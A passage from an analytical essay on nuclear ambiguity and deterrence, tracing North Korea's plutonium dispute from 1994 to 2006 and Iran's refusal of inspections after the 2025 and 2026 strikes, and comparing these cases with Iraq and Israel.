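In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, offered to freeze the nuclear programme in return for talks. North Korea had unloaded the fuel rods but had not reprocessed them, so it had not crossed Perry's red line. A freeze could prevent reprocessing without a war. The expected toll of that war and Carter's alternative to it explain the American decision better than fear of a hidden bomb does.

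### A deal that postponed the answer

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant, stop building two larger reactors and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material.

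American negotiators had wanted immediate inspections to determine how much plutonium North Korea had already made. Saunders (2003), in *Confronting Ambiguity*, argues that either result would have hurt Pyongyang. If inspectors found too little plutonium for a bomb, the United States would take North Korea less seriously and offer it less. If they found enough, the United States might refuse to make a deal. While the question stayed open, Washington had a reason to negotiate and could still hope to prevent a North Korean bomb.

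Saunders infers this motive from North Korea's behaviour, but a government that wanted to hide a treaty violation or protect a real weapon would also have refused the same inspections. His argument does explain how uncertainty could help North Korea whatever its motive. North Korea could offer to resolve the doubt in exchange for concessions, and the doubt might also have protected it against attack.

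The agreement delayed the inspections. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium work until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, though it had to do so before receiving the key nuclear components. According to Litwak, the Clinton administration accepted the delay as an unavoidable concession. The two larger reactors would have produced an estimated 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 bombs. Preventing that production mattered more to Washington than learning whether North Korea already had one or two bombs.

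The consortium aimed to finish the light-water reactors by 2003, but workers were only pouring concrete for the first one in August 2002. The agreement collapsed a few months later, before the inspections were due, leaving the question that had caused the crisis unanswered.

North Korea also profited from suspicion about a site with nothing nuclear in it. In 1998 American intelligence feared that a large underground facility at Kumchang-ri might be part of a secret plutonium programme. North Korean negotiators demanded payment for a visit. The United States refused to pay directly but greatly increased food aid after its inspectors went there in 1999 and found no sign of nuclear activity. Saunders thinks the episode shows that a nuclear bluff was possible. North Korea may not have planned one, though, since it could have simply taken advantage of an American mistake.

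### How the American estimate hardened

From 1993 to mid-2001, American intelligence agencies consistently said in public that North Korea had made enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons. Many people took this to mean that North Korea had the weapons, though the agencies had not said so. Pollack traces how the agencies' wording then changed.

| Date of public statement | What it said about North Korea |
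|---|---|
| 1993 | It had produced enough plutonium for at least one weapon, possibly two |
| December 2001 | The agencies had judged in the mid-1990s that it had produced one weapon, possibly two |
| November 2002 | The United States had assessed since the early 1990s that it had one or possibly two weapons |
| January 2003 | It had probably produced enough plutonium for at least one weapon, possibly two |

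The statements of 2001 and 2002 treated the device as built, although having enough plutonium does not mean having a working device. They also claimed that the agencies had reached this conclusion years earlier, but it had not appeared in the agencies' public reports.

Pollack identifies no new evidence about the plutonium or a finished weapon that would explain the change. The Yongbyon plants had been frozen since 1994, and in 2001 senior Bush administration officials acknowledged that North Korea was keeping to the agreement. The new intelligence of 2001 and 2002 was about uranium enrichment, which could not show that North Korea had built a plutonium bomb a decade earlier. The agencies may have had secret evidence, but then it is hard to explain why the CIA returned to the older, more cautious wording in January 2003. More likely, officials became readier to assume the worst about evidence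 they already had. The firmer version remained in use after the CIA dropped it. In an article published in March 2003, Saunders wrote that the agencies had concluded in the mid-1990s that North Korea had probably built one or two bombs.

### The uranium dispute and the end of the freeze

In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret uranium-enrichment programme, but he gave no detailed evidence. According to the State Department, the officials first denied it, then First Vice Foreign Minister Kang Sok Ju admitted to a secret weapons programme and claimed a right to nuclear weapons and "more powerful things as well". North Korea later denied having any enrichment programme.

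In November 2002, the CIA said North Korea was building a plant that could eventually enrich enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, but it thought the plant was at least three years from operating. Pollack stresses that North Korea therefore had no working enrichment plant to declare, and that it might have wanted one partly to fuel its promised power reactors. The suspicion that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium was sound, since it now has several enrichment plants, but their existence does not show how far it had got in 2002.

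The Bush administration responded by ending the Agreed Framework. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, restarted its reactor and began reprocessing the 8,000 fuel rods. Litwak cites Daniel Poneman, a negotiator of the 1994 agreement, who complained that Washington had given up a freeze on a plutonium programme of known size to confront a uranium programme of unknown size. Litwak thinks Washington could have stopped the fuel oil shipments but kept the freeze.

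This time North Korea crossed Perry's red line, and the United States did not attack. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the administration did not share its predecessor's policy of attacking if Yongbyon restarted. The administration was preparing to invade Iraq and did not want a second crisis. After the reprocessing, its main concern became keeping the plutonium from leaving North Korea and, above all, from reaching terrorists.

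When the United States invaded Iraq, which had no bomb, it had reasons to spare North Korea besides the possibility that North Korea had one. North Korea still had artillery near Seoul, and the invasion of Iraq was occupying much of the American military. Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father in 1994, does not seem to have felt safe. He disappeared from public view for 50 days during the Iraq war, while the United States was sending more bombers to the region.

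### Showing the plutonium but not the bomb

In January 2004 North Korea let a small group of Americans into Yongbyon, the first foreigners to enter its main nuclear plants since it expelled the inspectors. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts showed him the cooling pond and convinced him that the fuel rods were gone. They also handed him a sealed glass jar of what they said was plutonium metal. It was heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium would be, but he could not identify it for certain with the tools he had.

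The tour persuaded Hecker that North Korea could reprocess fuel and make plutonium metal. But he told the US Senate that he had seen nothing that let him judge whether the country had a nuclear deterrent (Hecker 2004, *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*). According to a Senate staff report published by the Nautilus Institute as *North Korea*, his hosts did not let the visitors meet anyone who might have designed or built a weapon.

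Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan told the visitors that North Korea, unlike Iran and Libya, had weapons of mass destruction, and that they had seen evidence of its "nuclear deterrent". According to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 January 2004* (2004), he also said his country had chosen the "plutonium path to a deterrent". Yet he was the official, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, who feared that the United States might act against North Korea if the visitors reported that it already had nuclear weapons.

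He apparently wanted Washington to take the weapons seriously without having proof that would force it to respond. The visit was also a bargaining move, and the Arms Control Association reported that he warned the Americans that delay was not in their interest. His caution would make sense against what Baliga and Sjöström called a "tough dove", a rival that might tolerate a suspected bomb but attack a confirmed one. His remarks are the clearest statement by a North Korean official of why the government might prefer doubt to disclosure, though he may have exaggerated the danger to make his country look threatened.

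North Korea gave up this caution about a year later. On 10 February 2005 its foreign ministry announced that the country had made nuclear weapons for self-defence. That September, in talks with the United States and four other countries, it promised to abandon them, but on 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device. Litwak notes that many people had expected fear of China's reaction to prevent a test, whereas North Korea had correctly judged that the punishment would be bearable. The explosion was small, and American intelligence put its yield at less than a kiloton. It proved that North Korea had a nuclear device but not that it had a reliable weapon or a missile that could carry one.

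North Korea had reasons to declare in 2005 that it had a bomb. By then it had reprocessed enough fuel for several more bombs, so it had more to show and a single air strike was less of a threat. It had also restarted the reactor and extracted the plutonium without a US military response. An admission was now much less dangerous than Kim Gye Gwan had suggested. The lack of an attack after 2005 does not show whether doubt had protected North Korea earlier, because a declared bomb can also deter, as could the artillery North Korea had throughout.

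### Doubt about numbers and use

Rivals no longer doubt that North Korea has nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Strategically Ambiguous Nuclear Posture* (Cho and Petrovics, 2022) argues that they are now unsure whether those weapons would survive an attack, whether they could hit the American mainland, and whether North Korea would use them first.

A policy of striking first is meant to deter even a conventional invasion, but it needs weapons that commanders can fire quickly. Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, alone controls launches, and when Cho and Petrovics wrote, North Korea had not shown that it had deployed battlefield nuclear weapons. Openly adopting the policy might also tempt the United States to destroy the arsenal early in a crisis. A promise to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation would be hard to believe, because a government that feared losing them would have a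 reason to use them first. Cho and Petrovics therefore think North Korea mixes the two policies. A rival that cannot be sure of destroying every weapon may hold back even if most are vulnerable.

North Korea's public statements have been similarly unclear. Shortly before the 2006 test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2016 Kim said it would not do so unless hostile forces violated its sovereignty "with nukes", which could mean a nuclear attack or any attack by a country that has nuclear weapons. Cho and Petrovics acknowledge that the ambiguity may be accidental, since the government may not have settled its own policy and outsiders know little about it. In September 2022, soon after their article appeared, North Korea passed a law that allows it to use nuclear weapons if it judges that an attack on its leadership, even a non-nuclear one, is imminent. The law explicitly permits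 first use, but rivals still can't be sure what would trigger it.

The size of the arsenal is uncertain too. Inspectors have not been in the country since 2009, and analysts estimate the number of warheads mainly from its missile forces and how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably made. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the arsenal at about 60 assembled warheads, with material for at least 30 more (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). In August President Trump said North Korea had 57 weapons. The next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said it had 80 to 120 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026), then said he had taken the figure from a private institute. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reported a still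 higher estimate from a South Korean think tank.

These differences matter for planning missile defences or an attack on the arsenal, but even an arsenal of the lowest estimated size could destroy several cities. North Korea now seems more interested in advertising its growth than hiding it. It displays new missiles, and CNA's *North Korea's Kim vows 'exponential' boost in nuclear forces* (2026) reported that Kim has promised to expand its nuclear forces "at an exponential rate". In November 2026 the IAEA said that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to its Yongbyon enrichment plant within about six weeks.

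Unlike Israel, North Korea announces its weapons, and its rivals withhold recognition. American and South Korean officials rarely say how many weapons it has, partly because doing so might seem to accept North Korea as a nuclear-armed state. Asked in parliament whether Seoul recognised the arsenal, Ahn replied, "We can never officially acknowledge that." Kim wants that recognition, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), and has made respect for his country's nuclear status a condition for returning to talks with the United States.

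## Iran: inspectors shut out after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran is the closest test of whether a state gains by leaving its capabilities in doubt after an attack. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the two countries attacked again eight months later. Before the first attack, Iran had done almost the opposite. It let inspectors measure its uranium, and it wanted its rivals to know how quickly it could build a bomb.

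### An open threat to build a bomb

Iran halted a secret weapons programme in 2003 and then concentrated on enriching uranium, which kept the option of a bomb open without the penalties for building one. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, studied how Iran used that option in the regional conflict that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (*Texas National Security Review*, June 2026) treats the nuclear programme as one of three parts of Iran's deterrent. The other two were its missiles and drones, and allied armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

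At first the nuclear programme seemed to help deter attacks. Iran sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60% in November 2023, just after the IAEA's board had met without censuring it. In January 2024 an interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. He answered that Iran did not lack the capability and added, "I think we have achieved such deterrence." A month later one of his predecessors, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox.

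The United States twice persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. It was also slow to retaliate when Iranian-backed militias attacked its troops. Brewer attributes some of this restraint to the programme, but Washington was also trying to stop the war in Gaza from spreading and would have been cautious anyway.

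The threat became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus on 1 April, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for the reply, it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day. The Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting the sites warned that an Israeli attack on them would make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. He meant that Iran might abandon Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. The warning was a clear case of what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. Israel replied on 19 April with a small strike on air defences near a nuclear site, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

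The rest of Iran's deterrent then collapsed. In September 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. On 1 October Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel and did little damage. Israel responded on 26 October by destroying Iran's best air-defence systems and twelve of the machines it used to mix solid missile fuel. In December the Syrian government, Iran's only state ally, fell.

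Iran talked less about the bomb even as it lost its other deterrents. Its nuclear sites were probably in greater danger in October 2024 than in April, yet officials made very few nuclear threats between Iran's attack and Israel's reply. Eslami instead listed the legal steps Iran would have to complete before leaving the NPT. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to think such threats would invite an attack.

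Meanwhile, the technical work continued in secret. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian research in computer modelling, explosives and metallurgy that could help build a weapon. By July, US agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a crude bomb that it could build faster. The American and Israeli intelligence services still thought Khamenei had not ordered a weapon.

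This research was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack on 13 June 2025. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and much of the senior military command. The United States joined on 22 June and struck the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed twelve days of fighting.

### Why the threat failed

Brewer argues that Iran should have been a good candidate for deterrence without a bomb. It met Fuhrmann's conditions, including that the programme not be unambiguously intended for weapons. He thinks deterrence failed because the programme was advanced enough to frighten Iran's adversaries while Iran was too weak to protect it. Israel also had excellent intelligence, so it could expect to detect an attempt to build a bomb and strike before Iran finished. That made a threat to start building one much less effective.

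Israel considered bombing the main nuclear sites in October 2024 but held back. Brewer gives more weight to American pressure than to fear of an Iranian bomb in explaining this decision. The Biden administration had urged Israel to avoid the nuclear sites, and Israel did not want to risk American military aid. Israel went ahead eight months later, under an American president who was willing to approve an attack.

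Brewer's finding that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew is accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the nuclear advances caused the insecurity, because Iran lost its allies, its air defences and Washington's restraining influence on Israel over roughly the same months. His evidence better supports the smaller point that Iran's attempt to reduce the danger by toning down its statements while it moved closer to a weapon could not reassure governments that knew about the research.

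The period is also a poor test of whether doubt about a country's capabilities deters attack. Iran was threatening to build a bomb, not suggesting that it might already have one, and inspectors were still measuring its uranium. Serious doubt about the uranium began only when the bombing did.

### How the inspectors lost access

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it.

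On 2 July 2025 Iran brought into force a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection. Iran later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections.

The Cairo agreement lasted ten weeks. Britain, France and Germany had already moved to restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. They offered to wait if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but decided it had not done enough, and the sanctions returned in late September. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded that Iran account for its uranium without delay, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day.

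In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. American and Iranian negotiators were still discussing the nuclear programme in February when, on the 28th, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states export much of their oil.

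Inspectors nearly returned that summer. On 17 June Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum that set out in principle how to end the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported a week later that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the details. On 8 July the ceasefire collapsed after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the inspections of the bombed sites never took place.

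On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described the referral as the first in 20 years and attributed it to Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) put more emphasis on Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites.

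The 2006 referral led to a series of UN sanctions, but this one will probably lead to very little. Russia and China can veto any new measure, and the old sanctions are already back in force. Iran therefore has little more to lose at the Security Council by staying silent. A promise to lift sanctions would probably influence it more than a threat to add new ones.

By late November neither side had changed its position. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the undamaged power plant at Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. On 29 November Eslami again ruled out inspections of the sites that Israel and the United States had attacked.

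### The uranium that nobody can verify

When the IAEA last verified Iran's stock, in June 2025, the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of U-235. The agency counts 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran could make up to ten if it enriched the stock further. A few hundred working centrifuges could enrich enough for the first bomb within weeks.

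In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats believe Iran put its new enrichment plant in the same tunnels. But the IAEA told its members in November that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material, Reuters reported. If the plant works and the uranium is beside it, Iran could produce weapons-grade material without bringing anything to the surface. But Iran declared the plant only a day before the war, so it may never have finished equipping it.

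Other parts of the programme probably survived too. Raz Zimmt estimates in INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (August 2026) that Iran still has at least several hundred advanced centrifuges, many of its experts and large amounts of uranium enriched to lower levels. He adds that after the June 2025 war Iran worked to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz.

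American policy suggests that the United States knows some parts of Iran's nuclear programme well and others poorly. President Trump has threatened to attack Pickaxe Mountain, where satellites can watch the construction, so Iran's silence has not hidden that site. The United States has also offered a reward for information about the programme. It would have more reason to do so if it lacked details that satellites cannot supply, such as what is inside a tunnel, though the offer may simply be meant to unsettle Iranian officials.

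Depth has probably protected the uranium more than secrecy has. The Isfahan tunnels were already publicly known when the United States bombed them in June 2025, but according to Brewer its munitions could not reach the material inside. Iran would have had much of that protection even if it had told inspectors exactly what the tunnels contained. Secrecy matters more for anything Iran has moved elsewhere, and for centrifuges, which are easier to destroy.

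### Deterrence, bargaining or hiding targets

Iranian officials have given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In September 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The four Western powers replied, citing Grossi, that no technical obstacle remained. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reported that Najafi objected in November to Iran being held responsible for the lack of monitoring, which he said reversed cause and effect. PressTV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reported that Eslami required the IAEA to condemn the attacks first.

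Eslami also denied that Iran was keeping anything secret. He called the closure a wartime security measure and said Iran would not object to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war (Rahman 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Tehran says that anyone who presses for inspections while the war continues is trying to gather intelligence for further attacks.

These statements do not fit well with deterrence by doubt. A government that wanted its rivals to fear a hidden bomb would hint that it might have one and avoid offering proof that it did not. Iran has stayed in the NPT, and President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification" as part of a diplomatic agreement. Some members of parliament have demanded a bomb or predicted a nuclear test, but demanding a bomb implies that Iran does not have one.

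Doubt about whether Iran has a finished weapon would give it little protection unless its rivals thought one fairly likely. If they saw a 5% chance that Iran had secretly built a bomb, the attack threshold would be 0.05 × (10 − 3.4), or 0.33, using the earlier figures for a state that is probably not reckless. At an even chance, it would be 3.3. A threshold of 0.33 would deter only a rival with almost nothing to gain from an attack. Israel's estimate of the chance is probably low because of its record of penetrating the programme.

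Bargaining explains the timing better. Iran agreed to let inspectors return in September 2025, when it was trying to avoid the restored sanctions, and inspections were again expected after the memorandum of June 2026. Both times, the prospect of access disappeared when the wider diplomacy failed. Iran can trade information about its uranium for concessions only while nobody else has that information. North Korea was in the same position with its plutonium in 1994.

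Rahman reports that Iran refuses to negotiate over the nuclear programme until the war has formally ended, and that it wants Washington to accept its terms on the naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets. These steep demands may be an opening position, or they may mean that Iran is in no hurry to readmit inspectors because it values keeping them out for reasons other than bargaining.

The most obvious of those reasons is that Iran does not want to give its attackers a list of targets. A survey of the bombed plants would also show them how well their weapons had worked. This explains why Iran opens Bushehr, which nobody has bombed, and keeps inspectors away from Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. It also explains why Iran has not given the IAEA an updated written account of its nuclear material. Najafi's argument about safe access cannot explain that, because the IAEA can receive a document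 without sending anyone into a damaged tunnel.

A government that had moved uranium to a secret weapons project would also close the sites, withhold the document and blame the attackers. Outsiders cannot tell from the closure alone whether Iran is protecting its uranium from attack or preparing to use it in a weapon. An innocent motive therefore does little to reassure Iran's rivals, who have to consider that it may be building a weapon.

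Iran's desire to hide targets best explains which sites it has closed, while the timing of its offers to open them fits bargaining best. Iran may also welcome some fear of a hidden bomb, but nothing it has done since June 2025 requires that explanation.

### The debate in Tehran

Some Iranians want a deliberate policy of ambiguity. Zimmt, an Iran researcher at an Israeli institute, describes a public argument that grew sharper after each war. He warns that some officials who speak against nuclear weapons may be helping to conceal an effort to build them, though he thinks at least part of the disagreement is real.

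Many of those who want Iran to change its nuclear policy want it to build a bomb, and see ambiguity as at most a step towards one. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for nuclear weapons. The next month Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. Ahmad Naderi, a member of parliament's presiding board, proposed that Iran leave the NPT, then adopt ambiguity and finally test a weapon. He said that only these steps could save Iran from the fate of Iraq and Libya.

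The commentator Hamid-Reza Esmaeili Najjar also wants Iran to leave the treaty and become ambiguous, but mainly to gain leverage in negotiations with Trump. He points out, fairly, that accepting limits in 2015 neither ended the dispute nor prevented an attack. But leaving the treaty would not necessarily serve Iran better, since Israel and the United States might treat withdrawal as a decision to build a bomb.

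The reformist newspaper *Shargh* used the same two countries as Naderi to argue against ambiguity. It wrote that Iraq had aroused suspicion by keeping its capabilities unclear and resisting inspectors, and that the United States had invaded. Libya had denied its nuclear programme while hinting at it, and had to give it up months after Iraq fell. *Shargh* expected a similar policy in Iran to bring instability, a long low-level conflict or another full-scale war.

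These cases don't clearly support either side. Iraq supports *Shargh*'s warning about suspicion, but Saddam eventually readmitted inspectors and was invaded anyway. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme in 2003 and lost power in 2011 to rebels with Western air support. Khamenei took this as proof that Iran was right not to trade its programme for Western promises, so Libya is as much a warning about disarmament as about ambiguity.

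*Shargh*'s comparison with North Korea is more useful because it identifies what Iran lacks. North Korea stayed ambiguous until its test in 2006, but Iran is in a more volatile region, is in direct conflict with Israel and cannot keep its secrets from foreign intelligence. The last point has the most evidence. Israel and the United States detected the weapons research of 2024, and Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh that July with a bomb hidden in his bedroom in Tehran. Secrecy still brings suspicion on a state when its rivals can see through the concealment, but it gives little protection.

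Other Iranians doubt that even a finished bomb would keep the country safe. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior Revolutionary Guards adviser, listed ten attacks on nuclear-armed states or their forces. Zimmt replies that nuclear weapons might still prevent attacks that threaten a government's survival. The commentator Davud Heshmati argued that Iran would need nuclear tests, which it could not conceal, and a force able to survive a first strike. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor at the University of Tehran, thought it would need at least thirty bombs and ten tests. On that view, one or two bombs that nobody had seen would be nearly useless as a deterrent.

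Since the war of 2026, a growing number of people have argued that Iran already has a better deterrent in its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz. Mohsen Rezaei, an adviser to the supreme leader, said the strait was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs". Mohammad Reza Dehshiri, a scholar of international relations, described a shift from threatening military retaliation to threatening the world economy. The closure of the strait caused a global fuel crisis, and many observers thought the war's economic effects contributed to the Republican Party's heavy losses in the American elections of November 2026.

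Iran's threat to shipping does not depend on doubt, because everyone has seen and felt the disruption it can cause. In the model, the threat lowers the attacker's gain whether or not Iran has a bomb, much as the artillery near Seoul does for North Korea. The threat also survived the first weeks of an intense bombing campaign, unlike many of the missiles and allies Iran had relied on.

Iran had threatened for decades to close the Strait of Hormuz, but the threat did not prevent the attack of February 2026. American leaders either did not believe Iran could close the strait or thought the war was worth a closure. They now have a much better idea of the damage a closure does, so the threat may be a stronger deterrent against the next attack. Using the strait as leverage also carries risks, since the ceasefire of 2026 broke down over Iranian attacks on ships there.

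Zimmt concluded in August that Iran's leaders had not decided what to do about their nuclear program. Mojtaba Khamenei may feel less bound than his father did to stop short of a bomb, and the Revolutionary Guards have gained influence and confidence. Zimmt recommends that Israel and the United States convince Iran's leaders that building a bomb would endanger the government's survival. But the two countries already tried to overthrow the government when it had no bomb, so threatening to do so again will restrain its leaders only if they believe that holding back would prevent another attempt.

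### Whether silence brought on the second attack

Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and its enemies attacked again in February 2026. The new war was about much more than unverified uranium, so the refusal of inspections can't be assumed to have caused it. American officials said they wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but they also spoke of changing the government, answering the massacre of protesters and taking Iran's oil and gas. Brewer describes the strikes as an attempt to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces, and attributes them to Iran's weakness, the protests and the fear that Iran was rebuilding its military. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had lobbied Trump for a joint strike aimed at Iran's leaders.

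Israel first attacked in 2025, while inspectors still had regular access and on the day they were due to see the new plant at Isfahan. Iran suffered another major attack after shutting inspectors out of its main sites. Two attacks in such different circumstances cannot show which policy was more dangerous, and Iranian officials can reasonably say that openness did not protect them.

Shutting out inspectors may still have made the second attack easier to justify. Trump had claimed that the strikes of June 2025 "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but in his State of the Union address in February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it. The IAEA could not check the bombed sites, so nobody could independently establish what was happening inside them. Missing records played a similar part in the case against Iraq, but Iraq had no programme left in 2003, whereas Zimmt's account of work at Fordow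 and Pickaxe Mountain suggests that Iran was restoring some of its own. A rival could therefore have attacked because of work it had observed as well as work it only suspected.

The war is clearer evidence that doubt alone would not keep Iran safe. For eight months its enemies could not be sure where its uranium was or what Iran was doing with it, and they attacked anyway. If inspectors had counted the uranium in January 2026, they could have tested Trump's claim that the programme had restarted, but they could not have changed the protests, the ruined air defences or Netanyahu's wish to strike the country's leaders.

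## What separates ambiguity that protected a state from ambiguity that did not

Iran's enemies attacked it again after eight months of doubt about its uranium, but nobody bombed North Korea during fourteen years of doubt about its plutonium. The two countries differed in many ways besides what they hid, and so did Iraq and Israel.

| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Israel, since the late 1960s | North Korea, 1992–2006 | Iran, since June 2025 |
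|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked before it adopted ambiguity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What it hid | Its past programmes, then its lack of weapons | An arsenal it will not acknowledge | How much plutonium it had, and whether it had a bomb | Where its enriched uranium is, and what survived the bombing |
| Whether it existed | No significant stocks by the mid-1990s | Yes | Plutonium, yes; an early bomb, unknown | Uranium, yes; no known weapon |
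| Whom it meant to deter | Iran and, by one account, Israel | Arab states, later also Iran | The United States | Israel and the United States, if deterrence was the aim |
| Who else was watching | The United States | The United States | South Korea, China and the IAEA | European governments that could restore sanctions |
| Surviving retaliation without it | Little against the United States | Strong conventional forces | Artillery within range of Seoul | Missiles, and the power to close the Strait of Hormuz |
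| Outside protection | Some diplomatic help from France and Russia | The United States | China, to an uncertain extent | Russian and Chinese vetoes at the UN |
| Outcome | Invasion and overthrow in 2003 | Conventional attacks, but none that destroyed the state or its arsenal | No attack; first nuclear test in 2006 | Second major attack in February 2026 |

Iraq and Iran, the only two of these states that had already been attacked, both suffered another major attack. This does not show that ambiguity works only for states that have never been bombed, because the conditions that made the first attack attractive, such as weak defences or a hostile superpower, mostly remained before the next one. A fair test would compare Iraq and Iran with similar states that opened everything to inspectors after an attack, and neither Israel nor North Korea can serve as that comparison.

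The four outcomes are also not equally strong evidence. The attacks on Iraq and Iran show that doubt was not enough to protect them, but the lack of an attack on North Korea doesn't show that doubt helped, because the artillery, South Korea's objections and Carter's visit could each have been enough to prevent one. When no attack happens, there is no decision to examine, and officials who held back may not know themselves which danger influenced them most.

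### What the safer states had

The clearest difference is in what each state could do to an attacker without the weapons it was ambiguous about. North Korea could shell Seoul, and Israel had repeatedly beaten its neighbours in conventional wars. Iraq could do little to the United States in 2003, and Iran had lost its best air defences and much of Hezbollah's arsenal by the time Israel attacked. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, found a similar pattern across many more cases. Preventive conflict was most likely when a dominant power faced a rising state that was still weak in conventional forces, and less likely when the rising state was approaching equality with its rival.

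A state with strong conventional retaliation may not need ambiguity, as North Korea's artillery suggests. The threat of retaliation deters only if the rival believes it beforehand, which is a reason to display the capability. Iran had not yet shown that it could close the Strait of Hormuz when its enemies attacked in February 2026.

Outside protection separates Israel from the other states. Ambiguity contributed to that protection, since Israel's silence about its arsenal was one of the conditions of American tolerance. But the effect of ambiguity is hard to isolate, because the United States also supplied aircraft, money and diplomatic cover, among other support, which would have made Israel hard to attack even with a declared arsenal. China was North Korea's treaty ally, but it is unclear how much this influenced Washington in 1994. Iraq and Iran had partners that could vote for them at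 the UN but would not fight for them.

The outcome also depended on whether the most powerful outside government wanted the ambiguity resolved. American presidents found Israel's silence convenient, and in 1994 Washington agreed to wait years for North Korea's plutonium accounts. After September 2001 it was no longer willing to wait for Iraq's. Doubt about Iraq's weapons was much the same in 1999 as in 2002, so doubt alone cannot explain the timing of the invasion. Washington's view of the danger had changed, as had its other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. Those changes confound any comparison between Iraq and the states that Washington tolerated.

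Finally, Israel and North Korea had real capabilities behind their ambiguity. North Korea could end the doubt by testing a bomb, whereas Iraq could neither produce a weapon nor prove that it had none. However, the success of states with real capabilities is weak evidence that doubt itself deters, because a rival who is almost certain that a bomb exists is deterred mainly by the bomb. Iran's uranium was also real, but it did not prevent the second attack.

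### Disputes involving states that could build a bomb

Statistical studies can include the uneventful years when rivals quietly decided against a confrontation, which famous cases leave out. The best-known of these studies examine nuclear latency, the ability to make material for a bomb without having built one.

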